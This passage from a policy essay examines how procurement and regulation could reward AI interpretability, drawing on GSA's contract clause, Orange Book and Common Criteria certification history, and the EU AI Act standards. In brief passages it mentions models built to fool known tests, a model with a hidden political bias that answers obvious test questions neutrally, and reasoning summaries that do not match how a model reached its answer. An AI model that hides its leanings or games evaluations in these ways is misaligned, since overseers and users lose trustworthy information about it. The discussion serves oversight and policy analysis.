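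Basing the requirement on what a system records could discourage vendors from learning more about their products. The more a vendor's system records, the more the vendor must summarise for the government. Dranove and Jin describe the same incentive for drug companies. The effect may be small, because vendors have other reasons to keep records, such as finding faults, but it works against the purpose of the requirement.

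### A summary of steps and the cause of an answer

In the passage that Zava quotes, GSA's clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This is accurate and protects officials from reading too much into the summary. It also means that a vendor can comply fully without knowing why its model produced any particular answer.

Suppose an AI agent helps an office decide benefit claims. It opens a claimant's file, looks up the eligibility rules, passes the case to a larger model and drafts a refusal. A summary could report each step correctly, and it would help an official notice that the agent had used last year's rules or that nobody had reviewed the draft. But it would not show whether the larger model refused the claim because of a missing payslip or because of the claimant's address.

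To find out whether the missing payslip or the address caused the refusal, the office could run the original claim 20 times, then 20 times with only the payslip added and 20 times with only the address changed. If the agent refused the original claim 18 times, the claim with the payslip twice and the claim with the new address 18 times, the missing payslip was a cause and the address probably was not. The summary of steps would look almost identical in all three sets of runs.

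A summary of the model's written reasoning might mention the payslip, but Anthropic has cautioned that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which compares how faithful different models' reasoning is, notes that the GPT and Gemini models it tested and several recent Claude models already expose only a summary of their reasoning. Their developers would therefore have to do little new to meet a duty to summarise.

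### The government's right to run its own tests

Another part of the final clause could do more for interpretability. According to Zava, it lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, and requires the vendor to make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. An agency could test whether a system's stated reasons are true by changing the facts in many cases, as the benefits office did.

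Under the March draft, the government did not have to show vendors its tests. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected to undisclosed benchmarks in the June draft. A vendor might fairly want to know what standard it has to meet, but a vendor that knows the test can build a model to fool it, as Slack and colleagues did. The government could compromise by publishing the method and keeping the individual cases secret.

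The right to test covers the system's behaviour, so an agency that wanted to examine a model's internals would probably have to negotiate access separately. It would also have to pay for the tests and find people to design them. GSA allowed agencies to test for faithful explanations but did not instruct them to.

Agencies might not learn when a model becomes harder to understand, either. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased, weakens its safeguards or constraints, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. If a new version improved on all of these but its reasoning became harder to read, as happened to some extent with OpenAI's Astra, the vendor would apparently have nothing to report. But vendors must make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. An agency could use that time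 to compare the two versions' explanations.

### What vendors must document under M-26-04

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, had already told agencies what to ask of vendors in its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum carries out a July 2025 executive order that sets two requirements for the language models agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

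Vendors must give agencies enough information to judge whether a model complies. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists what this can include:

- a way for users to report problems;
- the developer's training activities;
- the system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions to the model;
- filters that block certain content;
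- red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour;
- the results of evaluations.

A vendor can supply all of this without examining the model's internals. The system prompt and training activities help an agency understand what the developer wanted the model to do, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended.

The demand for neutrality could still give the government a reason to want interpretability, because a model with a hidden political leaning might give balanced answers to obvious test questions and slanted ones elsewhere. One such model, from Sheshadri and colleagues, criticised AI regulation. The best prompting methods exposed this habit more often than a sparse autoencoder did, so an agency that cared only about detecting bias would have reason to buy those methods first.

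In the final clause, GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles. Will reported in *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law expert at George Washington University, took the changes as a sign that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that contractors and reasonably well-informed members of the public should be able to understand what such terms require. A clause that simply required an "interpretable" model would not meet that standard either.

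### What the clause rewards

For most developers, the cheapest way to comply is to improve their record-keeping with software that logs an agent's actions, summarizes them and makes the summary available to the agency. This software is useful for accountability, and some vendors may also offer it to private customers. But the clause gives developers almost no reason to invest in mechanistic interpretability or to check that their models' explanations are faithful, because they can qualify for the same contract without doing either, and the clause offers no higher price for this work.

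The clause does give an incidental advantage to models outsiders can study. Contractors do not have to pass the restrictions on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the design, weights, code and data. Goodfire's work on Olmo relied on this openness. But GSA granted the exception after companies complained about the treatment of open-source software. The exception saves contractors some paperwork and provides no payment for understanding a model.

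GSA could ask for more in the formal rulemaking. For high-stakes uses, a contract could require a system to state the main reasons for each decision, and pay a bonus if those reasons correctly predicted the system's decisions when the agency changed the facts in cases the vendor had not seen. Officials would only have to compare predictions with results, so they would not need a general ranking of interpretability. Vendors might earn the bonus by running many variations of each case instead of studying the model's internals, but the agency would still receive reasons it had checked. The bonus would have to cover the cost of producing those reasons. The agency pays $1 per user and has not yet offered to cover that cost.

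## Certified secure computers, from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Before GSA's clause, the US government had already tried to use its purchases to improve a quality that other customers overlooked, when it set out in the early 1980s to create a market for secure computers. A secure operating system doesn't run a payroll any better than an insecure one, and a buyer can't easily tell them apart until someone attacks. Anderson and Moore write that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers are not paid for strengthening their code. The government turned to certification. Its own experts would grade commercial products, and agencies would buy the ones with good grades.

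### The classes of the Orange Book

The demand for secure computers came from the armed forces. By 1970, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted a computer that could hold plans for its occasional classified flights while also serving people without security clearance. Experts advised that existing technology could not safely do both. The government first paid for research into special secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided to grade commercial vendors' products instead (Lipner 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

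A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) published the criteria in 1983, in a volume known as the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it two years later as a military standard.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can control who else reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
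| B1 | The system labels files by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly structured design and a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A protective core small enough for thorough analysis and testing | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces mandatory controls, which the owner cannot override. These stop someone with a lower clearance from opening a top-secret file, and stop a program from copying the file's contents into another file which that person can read.

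The NSA centre expected vendors to get their existing products evaluated at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the far more secure systems that the higher classes required. Vendors mostly stopped at the first two steps. Of the 76 evaluations, including repeats for new versions, 60 were at C2 or B1.

### What evaluators examined, and how long it took

Evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres studied a product's design, manuals and security tests, then decided whether it met the requirements of its class. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF software, which controlled access to mainframes, as a candidate for C2. IBM was surprised when RACF received only C1 in an early evaluation in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much. A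 competing product included it and received C2.

Other disputes arose because the people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators and vendors did not. For example, C2 required controls over "named objects", and evaluators and vendors argued about whether these included the channels that programs use to communicate. One entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

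By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 ratings. Vendors hired people to write these documents to satisfy the evaluators, but the engineers who built the product did not work from them.

An evaluation often took two to three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*. The government paid its evaluators, so the main burdens on a vendor were the paperwork, any product changes and the delay. A committee of the US National Research Council examined this delay in 1990. Its *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that vendors often received a rating only after replacing the product with a newer one. It also estimates that the first vendor to offer a security improvement had only a year or two to charge extra before customers expected it as standard. A vendor that waited for its certificate could therefore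 miss most of that period.

### Buyers who did not insist

The committee found that a lack of rated products had not detectably hurt sales, so vendors had less reason to accept the delay. Even agencies that were supposed to require rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with what they had.

The committee also collected 30 requests for proposals that agencies had issued in 1989. Five contained no security requirements. Thirteen referred to standards from the NSA centre or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but of the five defence requests in that group, three did not name an Orange Book class. Vendors could object that a strict requirement limited competition, and an Air Force purchasing office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because none met it.

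Sometimes an agency wanted security and could not wait for the evaluation. The software company Sybase began work on a B1 database in 1985 and released it in February 1990. The Air Force chose it for a system that tracked military flights around the world before the centre had finished the criteria for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to use the product for a full year before seeing any evaluation results.

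A 1987 directive, under a policy known as "C2 by '92", required agencies and their contractors to install C2-level controls by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. Vendors responded slowly. The centre had completed only 30 evaluations at all levels by the end of 1992, but it completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Because most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, an agency eventually had trouble buying one without a certificate.

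The policy therefore helped make certification normal, but only at a level that vendors could reach with products they already sold. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security, and C2's main features are now common. He leaves open whether vendors would have added those features anyway.

### What became of the most secure systems

Companies that aimed for higher ratings did badly. Honeywell's Multics, an operating system designed with security as a goal, reached B2 in 1985, but by 1990 its later owner was preparing to discontinue it. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a small security company. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled a system aimed at the top class because too few customers wanted it. Honeywell's SCOMP did better. It passed several evaluations, and a descendant was still on sale in 2014,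 the only survivor of these high-security systems.

The certificates let a buyer look up a product's class without understanding its design, so they should have helped these vendors more if hidden quality had been the only obstacle. But commercial buyers also placed little value on what the upper classes offered. The National Academies report that corporate security staff spent most of their time on employees who misused access they legitimately had, such as one who showed friends a backup of personnel files. Mandatory controls did little to prevent this, and they could make ordinary work difficult. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system that followed the standard model of mandatory security was almost unusable.

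Some of the benefit of security goes to strangers. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson repeats an argument by the economist Hal Varian about attackers who take over home computers and use them to flood a company's website. An owner might spend $100 to protect their own computer but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon. A certificate does not give owners more reason to pay for protecting others.

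The government shrank the market further by controlling exports. A vendor needed approval for each foreign sale of a B3 or A1 system. Officials had granted every application in the previous three years, about 15 a year, but large vendors earned around half their revenue abroad and did not want to risk being refused approval to export a mainstream product. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. A developer of interpretable AI would face the same difficulty if only government agencies paid for interpretability.

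### The Common Criteria

The NSA centre evaluated only American vendors' products, and European governments set up their own schemes. A company that sold in both markets might need two evaluations. In 1999, governments agreed to replace the Orange Book and its European counterpart with the Common Criteria, an international standard meant to let one evaluation be accepted in many countries.

The Common Criteria allow different security requirements for different products. A group of buyers, or an industry, can write a protection profile, which describes the threats a type of product must withstand and the protection it must provide. The vendor writes a more specific document, called a security target, for its own product and chooses one of seven assurance levels, which indicate how much analysis and testing the product will undergo. A higher level means a more thorough check of the vendor's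 claims, but those claims may still be modest.

In the American version of the scheme, the vendor chose one of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiated a fee. The laboratory tested the product against the security target and wrote a confidential report. A government office reviewed the work, issued the certificate and published a summary. A certificate meant that the product had met its stated claims. The committee that set federal policy on such purchases warned that a certificate alone did not mean the product was secure.

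Anderson's main criticism is that the commercial laboratories evaluating a product are paid by its seller. Under the Orange Book, government evaluators worked for the organisation that would rely on the product. He expects trouble wherever the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He gives the example of cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

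### When a certificate carries information

For a certificate to distinguish good products from bad ones, it must cost a bad vendor more than a good one. Let w be the extra profit it brings, G its cost to a vendor with a secure product, and B its cost to a vendor with an insecure one. Only secure products will carry the certificate if

G < w < B.

Suppose a certificate is worth $1 million to any vendor that gets it. A vendor with a secure product can get one for $400,000, but a vendor with an insecure product would first have to spend $2 million rebuilding it, so only the first vendor applies. If a laboratory will instead certify the insecure product in an unrealistic configuration for $600,000, both vendors apply, and buyers can't use the certificate to tell which product is secure.

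Certification may even mislead buyers. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman of websites certified by TRUSTe, an industry scheme. The certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious, for instance by trying to infect visitors with spyware. Dishonest operators apparently found it cheaper to buy the certificate than to reform.

In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model of forum shopping, a seller picks the most lenient certifier that will still convince buyers. Suppose, for example, that a product's value to buyers, minus its price, is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 1. The average is −1, so nobody buys it without a certificate. A laboratory that passes only products worth more than 0 would pass a quarter of them. One that passes everything above −1 would pass half, and those would be worth 0 on average, just enough for buyers to accept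 them. A still more lenient laboratory would convince nobody, so the seller prefers the second one, although half the products it passes leave their buyers worse off.

In this example, buyers' scepticism sets the limit, which works only if they know how strict each laboratory is. The Common Criteria weaken that limit because member countries recognise each other's certificates up to the fourth assurance level, and US policy calls for agencies to buy a certified product, whichever laboratory tested it. An official who only needs to satisfy the policy has no reason to find out which laboratories are strict.

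Anderson and Fuloria compare this with British school-leaving exams. Several companies sell the exams, schools choose the ones they think are easiest, and universities are reluctant to treat one company's grades as worth less than another's. In computer security, national authorities were supposed to prevent the same problem by licensing the laboratories, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of none that had lost its licence.

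Their account of a dispute in the late 1990s suggests why. Britain and Germany thought French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and hired an English laboratory to evaluate it. The British government accepted the result, even though this would make roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge it and damage confidence in its own laboratories.

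### Certified products that were not secure

A vendor can also leave the difficult parts of a product out of the evaluation. One certificate for Microsoft's Windows NT covered only workstations without disks, which few customers would have wanted. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that when a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove the feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw.

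A similar American scheme for encryption equipment gave its highest rating to the IBM 4758, a device for protecting secret keys. Anderson and colleagues found that they could extract keys by attacking the software that ran on it. Most of IBM's customers had not realised that the rating covered only the hardware.

In another case, the banking industry described British card terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". According to the protection profile, tampering with a terminal should have cost a criminal at least $25,000, but researchers found the two most common models trivial to tamper with. A laboratory had evaluated the terminals without submitting them for certification, and the bankers' association kept the results and the laboratory's name secret. The British agency that regulated the laboratories said it was not responsible.

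Accurate certificates also went out of date. In a GAO survey, 10 of the 18 federal agencies that had bought certified products reported that the list did not contain the latest versions. Vendors could request a check of only the changes in a new version, but Anderson and Fuloria argue that the scheme still worked badly for operating systems that need monthly patches. An agency might have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and an uncertified version that fixed it.

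From July 2002, US policy required systems that handled classified information or intelligence work to use certified products. Agencies could postpone compliance case by case if the certified products did not meet their needs or use current technology. A vendor that expected such postponements had less reason to seek a certificate.

### Evidence that evaluation improved products

The 2002 requirement brought vendors into the scheme. The American list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, and 15 of the 18 agencies reported some benefit.

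This is better evidence than a count of certificates, because it suggests that the process changed some products. But it comes from people who ran the scheme, paid for it or bought through it, and GAO had no comparison with vendors that stayed out. The scheme's managers had not measured whether it worked. The laboratories knew what they had found and fixed, but they had signed confidentiality agreements with the vendors. GAO recommended that the managers consider publishing totals, which would have revealed little about any one company.

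Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had once prepared products for evaluation, defended the scheme with more reservations. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) sums up his findings by adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, calling the scheme the worst one except for all the others. Smith also said that vendors sought evaluation for business reasons, not technical ones. This fits the response to the 2002 requirement, because vendors could want to be on the list even if evaluation didn't make their products safer.

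In the late 1990s, more and more people outside the vendors began searching commercial software for security holes, and their findings showed that certified products withstood attack no better than others. The governments that ran the Common Criteria eventually saw no benefit in detailed examinations that required extensive design documents. They moved to narrow requirements for particular features, with tests to confirm that those features work. In 2014, the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

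Lipner, one of the Orange Book's reviewers, concludes that its drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits. He later led Microsoft's programme for building security into software during development, an alternative to evaluating finished products, so he is not neutral. But the scheme's own managers had reached a similar conclusion about detailed evaluation.

### Where interpretability differs

Outsiders exposed the weakness of security certificates because anyone with a copy of a certified program could look for security flaws in it. Most frontier developers do not let the public examine their models' internals, and an unfaithful explanation does not lead to a break-in that would expose the problem. A worthless interpretability certificate could therefore keep its reputation longer than a worthless security certificate.

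Security evaluators could also test some features and get a definite answer, such as whether a user without clearance can open a secret file. There is no comparable test of whether someone understands a large model. If certifiers of interpretability followed the later Common Criteria and kept to features they could test, they might certify little more than the summaries of steps that GSA asked for.

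Delay would also be a bigger problem. A developer releasing models at OpenAI's late-2026 pace would release at least nine more during a two-year evaluation.

Users would probably resist separable interpretability less than they resisted mandatory controls, because it would not interfere with their work, but that alone would not make buyers pay for it.

Authorities could also test the certifiers of interpretability more directly. The US security scheme reviewed its laboratories every year and made them take proficiency tests, but accreditation did not guarantee their results. For AI, a government could give each laboratory systems with planted faults to find, and withdraw the licence of any laboratory that did badly. The grounds for revoking a licence would then not depend on a dispute over a particular company's product.

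## The EU AI Act and the standards written for it

A company that ignored the Common Criteria could still sell its software to private customers, but the European Union's AI Act bars high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, from the European market unless they meet a list of requirements. One requirement concerns how well users can interpret a system's output, so the Act sets a minimum quality standard for something close to interpretability.

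### Why a floor can help

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) extended Akerlof's analysis to minimum standards. Akerlof's used cars, which ranged evenly in quality from 0 to 2 and did not sell, can illustrate the idea.

Suppose inspectors bar every car with quality below m. At a price p, owners offer cars with quality between m and p. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so the average car offered is worth 3(m + p)/4 to them. They bid the price up until it equals that value, which gives p = 3m. With a floor of 0.5, the price is 1.5 and half of all cars sell. With a floor of two thirds, every permitted car sells, and the traders gain 0.44 per car out of a possible 0.5. A higher floor only prevents good trades, and at a floor of 1 the gain falls to about 0.38.

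Even the best floor keeps a third of the cars off the market, although buyers would value each of those cars more than its owner does. Leland found that floors do the most good where buyers care strongly about quality, quality is cheap to provide, and low-quality versions are worth little to anyone. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own floor may set it too high, since keeping out cheap competitors raises prices.

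### How a floor changes competition

In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), Uri Ronnen studied markets with two sellers and buyers who can see quality. One seller offers a good product and the other a poor one, because similar products would force them to compete harder on price. A minimum quality standard makes the low-quality seller improve. The high-quality seller then improves too, to stay distinct, but by less, so the products become more alike and prices fall relative to quality.

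For example, suppose a buyer gains θq − p from a product of quality q and price p, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. Developing quality q costs a firm q²/2000, and supplying each customer costs nothing. The firms choose quality first, then prices.

| | No floor | Floor of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the better product | 253 | 260 |
| Quality of the cheaper product | 48 | 80 |
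| Price of the better product | 108 | 97 |
| Price of the cheaper product | 10 | 15 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Profit of the high-quality seller | 24.4 | 19.0 |
| Profit of the low-quality seller | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Every buyer is better off with this quality floor, and buyers gain more in total than the sellers lose. But a floor above about 96 would make the cheaper product unprofitable. Its seller would leave the market, the remaining seller would charge 125 for a quality of 250, and only half the people would buy.

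Everyone in this example wants more quality if it costs nothing, but buyers of AI may disagree about interpretability, particularly if it means giving up something else. A hospital that wanted the most accurate diagnoses could lose access to its preferred system if the law required interpretable models. In a more extreme case, Mohammadi and colleagues' model, requiring full explanations can drive both firms out of the market.

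Ronnen's high-quality seller also exceeds the minimum standard only because buyers can see the difference and pay for it. If buyers cannot tell how interpretable a system is, its developer has no reason to do more than the law requires and will probably do only that much.

### Why firms want their own method in the standard

A minimum requirement for interpretability needs a method of measuring it, and firms have a lot to gain from choosing that method. Suppose one developer uses readable models and another explains complex models with a tool such as SHAP. Each would spend €1 million to comply with a standard based on its own approach and €6 million to comply with one based on its rival's. The €5 million difference gives both good reason to send engineers to the committee that writes the standard. A company that sells explanation tools could gain even more, because a standard based on those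 tools would make every regulated developer a potential customer.

Each developer may still prefer its rival's standard to none, if it would otherwise have to prove compliance case by case. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this kind of conflict in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). They found that committees are more likely than markets to reach a common standard, but take longer because each side holds out for its own. One way to end the dispute is to require something both sides already do, such as documenting their products.

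### What Articles 13 and 86 require

Article 13 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own names. They must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as banks and employers. Providers must also supply clear and correct instructions for use covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements.

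Two items in the instructions concern explanations more directly: the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to include these only "where applicable" and does not specify when that is. Article 14, on human oversight, adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly.

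If a deployer's decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, but not critical infrastructure.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, reads this as a right to learn what part the system played, not why it produced its output. On that reading, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that a computer-generated score counted heavily and that an employee reviewed the case, without having to explain why the score was low. A court might read "main elements" more strictly, since the reasons for a low score may be the main reasons for the refusal.

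European data protection law may give the applicant more. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published by a German engineering association, says that people subject to automated decisions may be entitled to understandable information about how the system used their data. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a formula was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An expert with access to the model can test whether such a counterfactual explanation is true.

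A provider that breaches Article 13 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Transparency and Information to Deployers*, a compliance guide. For most companies the limit is the higher of the two, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. This fine does not apply to breaches of Article 86, for which member states set the penalties.

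### General-purpose models

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini come under separate rules. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. None of these duties requires a developer to find out why its model produces a particular output.

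A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its transparency chapter centres on a form covering the model's design, training and distribution. The safety chapter mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. A developer could probably follow the code without studying its model's internals, much as it can comply with California's SB 53 by describing behavioural tests.

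If a developer builds a high-risk product on its own model, it must also meet Article 13. If another company builds the product, that company becomes the provider and needs enough information from the developer to comply. Schnurr notes that providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access this requires. But a small company has little influence over a large developer, as contractors told GSA, and Article 13 gives it no clear standard of interpretability to demand.

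### From the law's wording to a test

A provider cannot test its product against the words "sufficiently transparent". Since 1985, the EU has usually dealt with this by putting general requirements in law and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, the process has four main steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on subjects such as transparency and human oversight.
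2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies collect public comments and vote.
3. An annex to each standard lists which of its clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act.
4. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonised standard.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the provider, but they have to show what is wrong. Using the standard is voluntary, but proving compliance another way is riskier and may cost more.

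The presumption matters because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, except biometric systems, may assess their own compliance. A standard could require only that the manual include a section on interpreting outputs, which a provider can check in a minute. It could instead require the provider to take 100 past decisions, change the factor given as the main reason for each, and confirm that the result changes in at least 80 of them. Either standard would apply Article 13, but only the second would give providers a reason to pay for faithful explanations.

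### What the drafts cover

The committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to a Serbian project notice, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*. It later divided them into three parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency part, prEN 18229-2, as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. This part was still a draft in November 2026. VDE calls instructions for use the core element of transparency and recommends the draft as practical guidance.

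The human oversight part, prEN 18229-3, is further along. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has a clause of about a page called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", which covers support and training material for the people who oversee a system. Clauses of similar or greater length cover how these people can disregard, override or reverse an output, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In the draft, interpretability is a way to help an employee decide when to intervene. An explanation that was only roughly faithful could still help with that, and a warning that the system was uncertain might help more.

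ISO and IEC, which write international standards, have published two relevant documents, both listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) by Portail Qualité, from Luxembourg's standards authority. TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability. It is a technical specification, which has less authority than a full international standard, and it helps an organisation choose among methods but does not set a pass mark. The other, 12792, is a transparency taxonomy that sorts the kinds of information different people may need about a system. Europe has adopted it as a European standard, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2026), but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

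Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, uses logging as an example to describe how the international and European committees divide the work. International standards supply the technical foundations, and a European standard adds what the Act requires. If JTC 21 treats transparency the same way, European providers will get a shared vocabulary and a list of methods from ISO and IEC, but JTC 21 will have to write any test itself, with little international work to copy. A testing document that VDE quotes defines explainability as a "level of understanding" but gives no scale for measuring that level.

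The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC.

### Who writes the standards

Members of JTC 21 come through national standards bodies, and many work for companies that will have to comply. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the 143 members it counted represented companies or consultancies. This does not prove that they weakened the drafts. Engineers from these companies know what is technically possible, and a committee without them might write requirements nobody could meet. But, as the economics of standards would predict, they also have incentives to favour familiar and inexpensive methods.

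Outsiders struggle to find out which happened. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), all ongoing projects are confidential. Anyone could comment on the human oversight draft until October 7, 2026, but a copy from DIN cost at least €105.20. The European Ombudsman received a complaint about the process from a party that had already questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts.

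Applicants who are later refused would benefit most from strict rules on explanations, but they are unlikely to follow the drafting of the standards. Each has little at stake before a refusal, while a developer may save millions through a single clause. Trade unions and consumer groups can represent applicants, but they have fewer engineers to send than developers do.

### The delays

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including those on transparency and human oversight, were still under development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It described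 the code of practice as comparable to harmonised standards, but the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is dated July 8, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and took effect on July 27. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, Article 13 will apply from December 2, 2027, which is 16 months later than planned. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

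The European Commission gave three reasons for a delay: the standards were missing, some countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, and companies faced higher costs without guidance. The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. That would have spared companies from obeying rules they could not interpret, but it would also have rewarded committee members whose employers benefited from delay. Fixed dates remove most of that reward, unless companies expect another postponement.

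The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus mainly provided more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. Someone who wanted stricter interpretability rules could make a similar complaint, since the omnibus did not change the wording of Article 13 and providers still do not know when its explanation requirements are "applicable".

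### Explanations or instructions for use?

Those who expect the Act to create demand for interpretability can point to guidance written for engineers. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches explainability techniques to particular paragraphs of Article 13. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes further, advising providers to use the simplest model that is accurate enough and to report what would have changed a decision.

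AESIA gives the example of a system that grants financial aid to families. AESIA would not consider the system transparent if it told a refused family only "no". The official in charge should be able to learn which criteria led to each refusal, and the family should learn in what circumstances it would have qualified. A provider that followed this advice would need software to produce the explanations and, if it wanted to be sure they were true, a way to check them. But AESIA's guide is not binding, and AESIA expects to update it as the standards develop.

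Schnurr reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of interpretability. The broad kind is an understanding of how a system works in general and where it tends to fail, and the narrow kind is an understanding of why it produced a particular output. He argues that information of the broad kind can generally satisfy Article 13, and that providers could supply it by extending model cards, the short documents many developers already publish about their models.

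Schnurr argues mainly from the known weaknesses of readable models and of tools such as LIME and SHAP, and from the lack of an accepted measure that a standard could use. He adds that employees who see a plausible but false explanation may also follow it in later cases. He would require readable models or individual explanations only for particular uses, after an analysis of whether they work and what they cost.

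The Centre on Regulation in Europe published Schnurr's paper as part of a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Both companies would save money if documentation were enough. However, Schnurr wrote in a personal capacity, and earlier research that was not commissioned for such a project gives similar reasons to doubt that current methods can support a general requirement.

The two readings would require a provider to tell a bank very different things about a credit model it buys. The instructions might state that the model ranks applicants correctly 80 percent of the time, that a score below 600 means a high risk of default, and that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories. An employee could then interpret a score of 580 in Schnurr's broad sense and treat it with caution if the applicant had a short credit history. But neither the employee nor the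 applicant would know whether missed payments or something else had produced the score. AESIA's approach would require the provider to tell them.

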